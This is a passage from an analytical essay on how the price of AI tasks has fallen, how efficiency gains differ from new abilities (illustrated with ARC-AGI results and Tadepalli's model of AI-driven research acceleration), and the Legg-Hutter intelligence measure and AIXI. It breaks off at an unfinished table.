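Compute per task leaves out the developer's profit. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). If the newer model in the example is a tenth of the size of the older one, five times as many tokens take half as much compute, which matches the fall in price. But if the models are the same size and the developer has accepted a lower profit, the task takes five times as much compute, even though it costs half as much. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened,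 because companies rarely disclose the size of their best models.

Counting operations also misses improvements in how well chips handle a particular kind of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Energy per task does reflect better chips, and unlike price, it doesn't depend on profit margins.

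### Estimates based on token prices

The 50-fold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). For a given benchmark score, Epoch listed every model that reached it at a lower price per token than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices. GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat that score at 12 cents per million tokens. On the fitted line, the price falls 40-fold a year, although the first and last prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year.

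Epoch repeated this for various scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch used only prices from January 2024 onwards, the median rose to 200-fold.

The fastest of these trends, for the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, is fragile. It comes from just four prices over seven months, the last of them for Phi 4, which also scored 53%. Epoch puts the standard error on such scores at around three percentage points, so Phi 4 could easily have missed the threshold. Replacing Phi 4 with two later models that scored higher, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reduces the estimated rate of price decline from about 900-fold to about 150-fold a year.

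Epoch left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens. For the other models, it checked six trends and found that the cost of running the whole benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the trend where the two rates differed most, one was 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold. The token price was therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of a task for the models Epoch included, but not for the reasoning models that have since become standard.

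Du (2026) tracked token prices by market tier instead of by score and found much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, or 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship models showed no clear trend, partly because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. These figures are consistent with Epoch's because the models in each tier were also improving. Someone buying economy models paid roughly half as much each year for a better model.

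### Estimates based on whole tasks

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model on an entire benchmark. They took the number of tokens from Epoch's test records and the prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models, including reasoning models. They then fitted the equation

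log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and the logit is the inverse of the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score, so with natural logarithms the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main results are for "best-value" models, which no earlier model beat on both score and price. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year for these models and for larger samples, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. A value below 1 means prices rose. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

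| Models included | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | no estimate |
| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | no estimate |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first row as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified comes from only 13 prices, and its interval is wide enough to include no fall. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch's: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out the early period in which prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

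Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), also published by Epoch, reports a larger fall. According to Genewein and colleagues, the price of reaching a fixed score fell 13-fold a year on average across benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and science. Such an average can hide large differences between benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite research by Erol and others that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

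*The Price of Intelligence* is the exception. It multiplies each model's posted price by the output tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests, then applies a hedonic regression, which separates changes in price from changes in quality. The resulting index shows the quality-adjusted price of a task rising by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the interval runs from −0.61 to +1.45, where zero means no change. The three versions of the index begin in different months, so they cover slightly different periods.

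The main problem is that the token counts all date from July or August 2026, but the index applies them to every earlier month. It therefore misses any change in a model's token use over its lifetime. *The Price of Intelligence* acknowledges that its per-task figures cannot test the decline found in research on the "price of thought". The figures are therefore weak evidence against a 5-fold or 13-fold fall, but they show how little anyone can conclude about past task prices without token counts recorded at the time.

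### Margins, hardware and the cheapest model

A lower price can mean that a model needs less compute, that compute has become cheaper, or that the seller makes less profit. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes by studying open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model can charge much more until a rival catches up.

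On OTIS Mock AIME, prices fell 2.5 times as fast among all best-value models as among the open-weight ones, but on GPQA Diamond they fell only 1.2 times as fast. If shrinking profit margins explain the difference, they had a large effect on the first benchmark and a very small one on the second. Closed developers may also have found savings that open ones hadn't. Epoch looked for evidence that lower margins had driven the price falls it measured and found nothing clear.

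Hardware is easier to account for. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4. Dividing the open-weight rates by this factor leaves 3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on OTIS Mock AIME. From these results, they estimate that algorithms improve efficiency about 3-fold a year. This figure covers everything other than hardware and closed developers' margins, including better training data, distillation and software that serves many users at once. The confidence intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 or 8.

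Energy measurements suggest slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with that of Saad-Falcon and others, who found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. This works out to about 1.8-fold a year.

The difference between 1.8 and 3 can matter a lot in forecasts. Tadepalli ran simulations to test whether AI could keep accelerating AI research with no additional compute or human researchers. This happened in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty than any other input.

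Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that they fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that developers of the more capable models may have made more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The prices of older abilities may also have less room to fall, because the models that have them are already small. If so, the price of a newly achieved result may not keep falling at its initial rate for many years.

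Selecting the cheapest model also makes prices seem to fall faster. Epoch's method adds a model to the list only if it is cheaper than all the earlier ones, so the trend can never rise. In the table above, including models that were not the best value reduces the fall from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond. For all open-weight models the fall is only 1.2-fold, with an interval that includes a rise. The developers of some of these models were aiming for speed or for abilities the benchmark doesn't test, not for a low price at that score. The best-value figure is more relevant to buyers who can switch freely. Customers who choose a model for reasons other than price experience something closer to the figure for all models.

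### The rising price of the best result

The best available results became more expensive even as the price of a fixed result fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models were larger and reasoned for longer, which more than offset the savings.

An invented example shows how both trends can hold at once. Each row of the table gives the price per task over time for a fixed level of performance.

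| Level of performance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of year 1 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Best of year 2 | not available | $50 | $5 |
| Best of year 3 | not available | not available | $250 |

Along each row, the price falls tenfold a year. Someone who always uses the best model pays $10, then $50, then $250, a fivefold rise each year, because in any one year the newest level costs 50 times as much as the level before it. In general, if a fixed result becomes r times cheaper each year and the new best result costs m times as much as the old one at current prices, the cost of the best result changes by a factor of m/r each year. If r is between 5 and 10 and the cost of the best result rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, m would have to be between 15 and 180.

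The estimate for the best models is less certain than the one for fixed results, because few models set a record. Gundlach and colleagues had seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks, so a single unusually expensive model could change the trend considerably.

Some of the apparent progress in scores comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, the best-value models improved about half as fast as they otherwise did. The effect was much smaller on OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where the best models improved only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than the best-value models did at constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised scores in mathematics and programming without directly making each run more expensive.

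Higher costs also make progress harder to measure. Running SWE-bench Verified on a single model can cost thousands of dollars, a serious expense for a university group that wants to compare many models. Developers face a similar cost when they train models with reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt many tasks.

### How long the extra cost lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this cost could be a lasting burden on AI progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his reasoning and disputes part of it. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for more inference compute to benefit. If further progress depends on longer outputs, every use of a new ability will be expensive, because inference costs, unlike training costs, can't be spread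 over many users.

Ord also estimates, from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take two hundredfold increases in training compute.

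Epoch agrees that more inference compute is often the more efficient way to solve tasks already within a model's reach, but it doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axes. Better algorithms can also change the returns to training. In an experiment that Epoch cites, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, though the experiment used much less compute than o1 did.

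Epoch's main objection is that the cost of a new ability doesn't stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year.

Overall, Epoch estimates that the price of a fixed result falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It gives the example of an AI that can perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If the price fell 10-fold a year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A customer who values the work at $5,000 would then have to wait one year, compared with about 17 months if the price fell 5-fold a year and just over two years if it fell 3-fold.

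Epoch acknowledges that the fall in price could slow. Models may need a minimum size to work well as agents, however developers train them. Heavily distilled models tend to be less robust. Distilled models also do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured saving may not carry over to ordinary work.

Ord's and Epoch's findings partly apply to different customers. The models whose costs Ord compared on METR's tasks were all the best available when they came out, so his figures track the price of the best result, while Epoch tracks the price of a fixed one. A company that needs a particular job done can wait for the price to fall, but one that has to match its competitors' best models faces the rising cost that concerns Ord, even if last year's abilities are now cheap.

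Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a rising cost per task doesn't always mean lower efficiency, because models are also completing larger tasks. Suppose a model spends $1 on a job that takes a person an hour, and its successor spends $40 on one that takes a person a 40-hour week. The cost per task has risen 40-fold, but each hour's worth of human work still costs $1. AI risks becoming too expensive to use only if spending rises on tasks of the same size, and Redwood thinks most recent progress probably didn't depend on such a rise.

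A shortage of chips could widen the gap between the two prices. In its analysis of a possible compute shortage, Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities would become more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyday users would move to smaller models. Those users wouldn't necessarily lose any abilities, since Epoch also expects small models to catch up quickly with today's best.

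## Separating gains in effectiveness from gains in efficiency

A new system often costs less to use than its predecessor and also achieves a higher best score. How much of the improvement is a gain in efficiency depends on how well the old system would have done with a larger budget.

### A worked example

Suppose testers run an old and a new system on the same benchmark at three levels of spending.

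| Spending per task | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 60% |
| $10 | 60% | 72% |
| $100 | 70% | 80% |

The old system needed $10 per task to score 60% and the new one needs $1, so at that score the new system is ten times cheaper. If a tenfold saving were the only change, $1 spent on the new system would always buy what $10 bought on the old one. In the notation of the performance-cost curve,

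S_new(c) = S_old(10c)

If the only change were a tenfold cut in cost, the new system would score 70% at $10, because the old one scored 70% at $100. It scores 72%, two points more than the cost cut alone would produce.

At $100, the prediction depends on the old system's score at $1,000, which nobody measured. That score would be at least 70%, since the curve never falls. If it were exactly 70%, ten points of the new system's 80% would be left over. If the old system gained another ten points, as it did between $10 and $100, nothing would be left over. Its gains were shrinking, from 20 points to 10, so a gain of five is also plausible, which would leave five points over. Splitting the 80% would require testing the old system at $1,000.

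Even the two leftover points at $10 may not represent a new ability. The tenfold saving was measured only at a score of 60%, and it may be larger at higher scores. If the old system kept gaining ten points with each tenfold increase in spending, it would reach 72% at about $158, and the new system would be 16 times cheaper at that score. A pure saving could explain any score that the old system can reach with enough spending. Testers can safely report the saving at each score both systems reached. They should list higher scores separately, with the largest budget at which the old system failed to reach them.

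An average score can also hide new abilities. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the old system solves tasks 1 to 60 for $10 each and the new one solves tasks 11 to 70 for $1 each. Both score 60%, so the averages show only a tenfold saving. Only task-by-task results would show that the new system solves ten tasks the old one didn't and fails ten that the old one solved.

### Costs and scores on ARC-AGI-1

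ARC Prize publishes a score and a cost per puzzle for ARC-AGI-1, so we can try the method on real systems. In the table, the GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the Gemini 3 Pro figures come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
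| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the o3 preview's lower score at about 1/53 of the cost, while GPT-5.2 Pro beat its higher score at about 1/390 of the cost. The estimated saving therefore depends on which score is used, and so does the share of GPT-5.2 Pro's score that the saving can explain. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. With a 53-fold saving, that would match what o3 achieved for about $615. On a straight line between o3's two results, with cost on a logarithmic scale, o3 would score about 83% at that cost, which leaves nearly eight of GPT-5.2 Pro's points unexplained. A 390-fold saving leaves three points unexplained. If o3's line continued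 upwards, o3 would reach 90.5% at roughly $17,000 per puzzle, so a saving of about 1,460-fold would explain GPT-5.2 Pro's whole score.

ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 private puzzles, so the standard error on its score is about three points. A three-point difference would therefore be weak evidence of a new ability.

The result is clearer for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost about the same per puzzle as Gemini 3 Pro but scored 23 points higher, at 98%. GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached 90.5% at 22 times the price, so greater efficiency could account for 15.5 of those points. The other 7.5 are above every earlier score in the table. If the o3 preview's straight line is extended, it reaches 98% at about $450,000 per puzzle and passes 100% at a little over $1 million. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the real curve must flatten somewhere, perhaps below 98%.

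OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize estimates its costs from another model's token price. It has revised these estimates twice, switching to the price of o1-pro in March 2025 and to that of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. One figure on the foundation's page still works out at about $600 per million, apparently the o1-pro rate. That rate would also explain why the forum post gives $200 per puzzle for the cheaper o3 run instead of $26. With the same score and number of tokens, but a price of $600 per million, the more expensive run would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle, and GPT-5.2 Pro's saving would be about 2,900-fold instead of 390-fold.

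Results on individual puzzles are better evidence of new abilities. On ARC-AGI-1's 400 public puzzles, the o3 preview scored 91.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, so it missed about 34. The task list in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) has only four puzzles that Opus failed at both effort settings. Opus must therefore have solved at least 30 puzzles that o3 had failed even with so many samples.

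However, those puzzles had been public for years, and Opus may have seen them in training. ARC Prize (2025) found signs of such familiarity in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number. The foundation believes this familiarity helps models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't know how much. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect practice on one kind of puzzle, which the method can't distinguish from a broader improvement.

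The size of a gain in effectiveness also depends on which older system is used for comparison. ARC Prize argued that more computing power could not have brought GPT-4 to o3's level, and GPT-4o had scored only 5%, so o3 was clearly more effective than these models. But the foundation also reported that a combination of low-cost entries to its programming competition scored 81% on another private set. o3's 75.7% was below that score, and its 87.5% was a much smaller advance over it than over GPT-4o's 5%.

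Better software can also raise the old system's curve after its release. On ARC-AGI-2, a program by the company Poetiq that repeatedly checks and revises answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. A later model that scored 50% would appear to have new abilities if it were compared with Gemini 3 Pro alone, even though Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than that with Poetiq's software.

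ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated, so it can show little more about new abilities. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.5% on it at both "high" and "max" effort.

### How savings become new abilities

A gain in efficiency can produce a gain in effectiveness, because developers can reinvest what they save. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires a smaller investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance. The idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which describes the same two effects when models need less training data.

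Pilz and colleagues write performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement shifts the curve of performance against investment, and the access and performance effects are two ways to read the same shift. In the worked example, someone who needs a score of 60% saves $9 per task, while someone who keeps spending $10 gets 72% instead of 60%.

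Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, such as how accurately a model predicts text, from capabilities, such as solving programming problems. Performance improves smoothly with investment, but a capability may appear abruptly. Suppose a capability appears once a training run is equivalent to 100 units of compute at today's efficiency. The largest developer has 20 units and a smaller one has two. If training becomes five times as efficient, the largest developer's model acquires the capability. This is a gain in effectiveness because no earlier system had the capability, even though only efficiency changed. After another tenfold improvement in efficiency, the smaller developer can train such a model too.

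By then, the largest developer can afford the equivalent of 1,000 units and may have discovered another capability. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest investors to find new capabilities first and keep their advantage while older ones spread. That advantage grows if the leaders also increase their spending faster than others, but shrinks if performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further gains in efficiency help newcomers catch up but barely improve the leaders' results.

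Genewein and colleagues likewise think that growth in effective compute could unlock abilities that no current system has, however much we spend on running it. How quickly this would happen is uncertain. If each new ability requires several times as much effective compute as the one before, exponential growth in effective compute would produce only steady progress. But if abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they would grow exponentially too.

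### Where authors draw the line

Improvement on a familiar task is the hardest kind of gain to classify. Suppose a model already writes computer code, and its successor writes better code with the same amount of compute. According to Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) counts this as a gain in capability. Gains in capability, in this sense, include doing new tasks and doing better at tasks a system could already attempt, while a gain in efficiency means reaching a given level of capability with less compute.

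Tadepalli counts the better code as a gain in efficiency. He defines "capability" as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" as the useful output per unit of compute on those tasks. He assumes that quality and compute are interchangeable within a task, so doing it outstandingly is equivalent to doing it adequately with less compute. He rejects this assumption for research as a whole, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform the best AI researcher. He finds it more acceptable within a single task, though the same objection seems to apply to some tasks, such as choosing a research direction.

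The definition in *From AGI to ASI* does not always agree with either of them. If the better code solves a problem that no AI had solved before, it is a gain in effectiveness. If it solves the same problems more elegantly, it shows neither a new ability nor "equivalent outcomes" with fewer resources.

The classification also depends on what counts as one task. If each ARC-AGI puzzle is a task, a higher score means the model can do more tasks, which Tadepalli would call capability. If "solving ARC-AGI puzzles" is a single task, the same rise in score means better output on that task, which he would call efficiency. Two authors who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about which kind of progress is faster.

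### Tadepalli's model of AI research

Tadepalli chose his definitions to study whether AI could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion.

In his model, AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. L is the number of human researchers. X is the amount of AI labour, measured in the number of researchers it could replace, and it equals the available computing hardware multiplied by efficiency. Total research capacity R cannot exceed either of two limits:

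R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61.

The second limit explains why efficiency can't replace capability. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI can do half the tasks. With σ = 0.61, research capacity can't exceed the equivalent of about 590 researchers, even if AI labour is free and unlimited, because people must still do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 37,000.

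The first limit explains why gains in capability can't replace gains in efficiency. If the laboratory's hardware provides AI labour equal to 200 researchers, its total capacity can't exceed that of 300 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. New abilities would only spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Better efficiency would let the same hardware do the work of more researchers.

New ideas also become harder to find as research advances, so progress slows unless research capacity keeps growing. Tadepalli uses two "returns" to measure whether it grows fast enough. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the same ratio for the second limit, the most research that could be done with unlimited AI labour. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, because each round of research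 must add more research capacity than the next round needs.

### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of α from METR's 50% time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. To estimate how working hours are divided between short and long tasks, he uses 96 tasks in METR's suite that people had successfully completed under timed conditions. He assumes that above four hours their lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k).

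His estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% (1 − 2^(−1.31)) of the work that people still do. If people do half of all research work, their share falls to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. That share never reaches zero, so the model doesn't cover fully automated research.

The two returns are

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

where the g's are continuous yearly growth rates, so that a rate of g multiplies a quantity by e^g in a year. Efficiency grows at g_ν = 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year, which is an average of four published estimates with half the weight on inference prices. Research staff grow at g_R = 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, based on leading AI companies. The time horizon grows at g_h = 1.93, equivalent to doubling every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes a share s = 0.46 of that growth to better software and the rest to more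 training compute, which he excludes because he wants to know what would happen with fixed hardware.

These inputs give efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only capability returns were above 1 in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

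Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Eth and Davidson put the returns to software research between 1 and 4, but they start from fully automated research, so they have no separate condition for capability.

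### What the result depends on

The table uses Tadepalli's formulas to recalculate the returns after changing one or two inputs. The alternative values come from his paper, except the energy figure, which is the slower rate of efficiency progress that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

| Change | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Efficiency growth from inference prices alone | 1.36 | 3.45 |
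| Efficiency growth from energy measurements | 0.7 | 3.45 |
| Compute for experiments counts as research input | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| Research staff grow 23% a year, as across the whole sector | 4.4 | 14 |
| k fitted to tasks above one hour (0.52) | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| No substitution between tasks (σ = 0) | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Both k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 1.07 | 0.53 |

One reasonable change to the calculation can move the estimated efficiency returns above or below 1. The estimates depend heavily on how research effort is measured, because it appears in the denominator of both returns. OpenAI's staff has grown much faster than the sector's, so using the sector's figures implies that each additional researcher contributed more to the observed progress. The periods also differ, with most staff figures starting in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covering April 2024 to November 2025.

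The capability condition still holds under any one of these changes, but not under the last two together. It could also hold if the time-horizon trend were much slower. With the other inputs unchanged, a doubling about every 15 months would be enough for capability returns to reach 1. This partly answers the objection that METR's tasks exaggerate progress on real research.

The estimate of k is uncertain because it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. METR put the best models' horizons at 12 hours or more in early 2026, so from now on the calculation relies almost entirely on tasks longer than any in the sample. METR also chose these tasks to test AI, and they may not represent how a laboratory's researchers spend their time. Real models also lack the sharp cut-off that Tadepalli assumes, as GPT-5's uneven results on tasks near its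 horizon showed.

The model has two omissions that affect its result in opposite directions. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could hold back research even if automated researchers were plentiful. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgment.

Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI progress could focus on efficiency. At his baseline, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model, no matter how fast capability improved. But he counts better work at the same cost as efficiency, so the policy would have to limit more than cheaper computation. It would also have to limit improvements in how well AI does tasks it can already do, which many people would call gains in capability.

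*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), by Cunningham and others, also separates capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on measuring "reduced-form" elasticities, which describe how much one quantity changes in response to another without modelling the steps in between. For example, a laboratory could give its AI agents 10% more compute and record how much more research they complete. This approach needs fewer assumptions than Tadepalli's and, in particular, none about how task lengths are distributed. But it uses less historical data, so laboratories would probably have to run new experiments.

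## The Legg-Hutter score and what it counts as progress

Authors can disagree about whether better computer code is a new ability or a gain in efficiency, and about where one task ends and the next begins. These questions matter less for the Legg-Hutter score, because it covers every task that a computer program could generate. Genewein and colleagues describe progress as a rise in this score, which mostly works for effectiveness. But the formula has no term for compute, so greater efficiency raises the score only when a system uses the freed compute to perform better.

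### From an informal idea to a formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to express an ordinary idea of intelligence mathematically. They compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (about 70, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). They chose to formalise the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formula for this needs exact definitions of "agent", "environment" and "goal", and a rule for how much each environment counts.

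The agent and the environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, written π, is any rule that gives the probability of each action based on the history of observations, rewards and actions so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally.

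Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses whether zero, one or two coins will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two is right 64% of the time and guessing one only 32%. An intelligent agent would notice the bias after enough rounds and switch to guessing two.

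Legg and Hutter can't assume that every agent understands language, so they convey the goal through rewards instead of instructions, as an animal trainer does. Because the environment determines the rewards, a full description of an environment includes its goal. For example, chess with a reward for winning is a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

How well an agent scores can depend on when the test stops. Suppose a cautious agent earns 0.9 in every round, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. The cautious agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer is ahead after round 640. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment can spread its rewards over time differently. One might offer 1/2 for success in round one, 1/4 in round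 two, and so on. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe, even those that involve chance, because they want to capture flexibility. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

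There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple rules will do better on average.

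Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter write the complexity of an environment μ as K(μ) and weight the environment by 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The lengths depend on the reference machine, the computer chosen to run the programs.

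The score is the sum of the agent's values in all these environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest description, not on its difficulty. An environment with elaborate rules is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and a game with very short rules can be extremely hard.

### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It begins by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers every possible sequence of future events and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

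*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes it easy to see why no agent can score higher than AIXI. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its expected reward in a mixture of all the environments, each with a probability equal to its weight. AIXI maximises that expected reward, provided that AIXI and the score use the same reference machine, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes. AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence, because Hutter had defined AIXI earlier and the score derives from a ranking of agents designed around AIXI.

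AIXI has the best average, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying "yes" wins the player each of the first twelve notes, but saying it to the thirteenth gets the player shot. An intelligent player would have learned to say "yes" by then, while a player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

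No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Even if a program could, calculating all possible futures would take far too much computation. Genewein and colleagues therefore use AIXI as the theoretical end point of machine intelligence, which real systems can approach but never reach.

### A world with four environments

The arithmetic is easier to follow with only four environments, where an agent earns 1 in each one it has mastered and 0 in the others.

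| Environment | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
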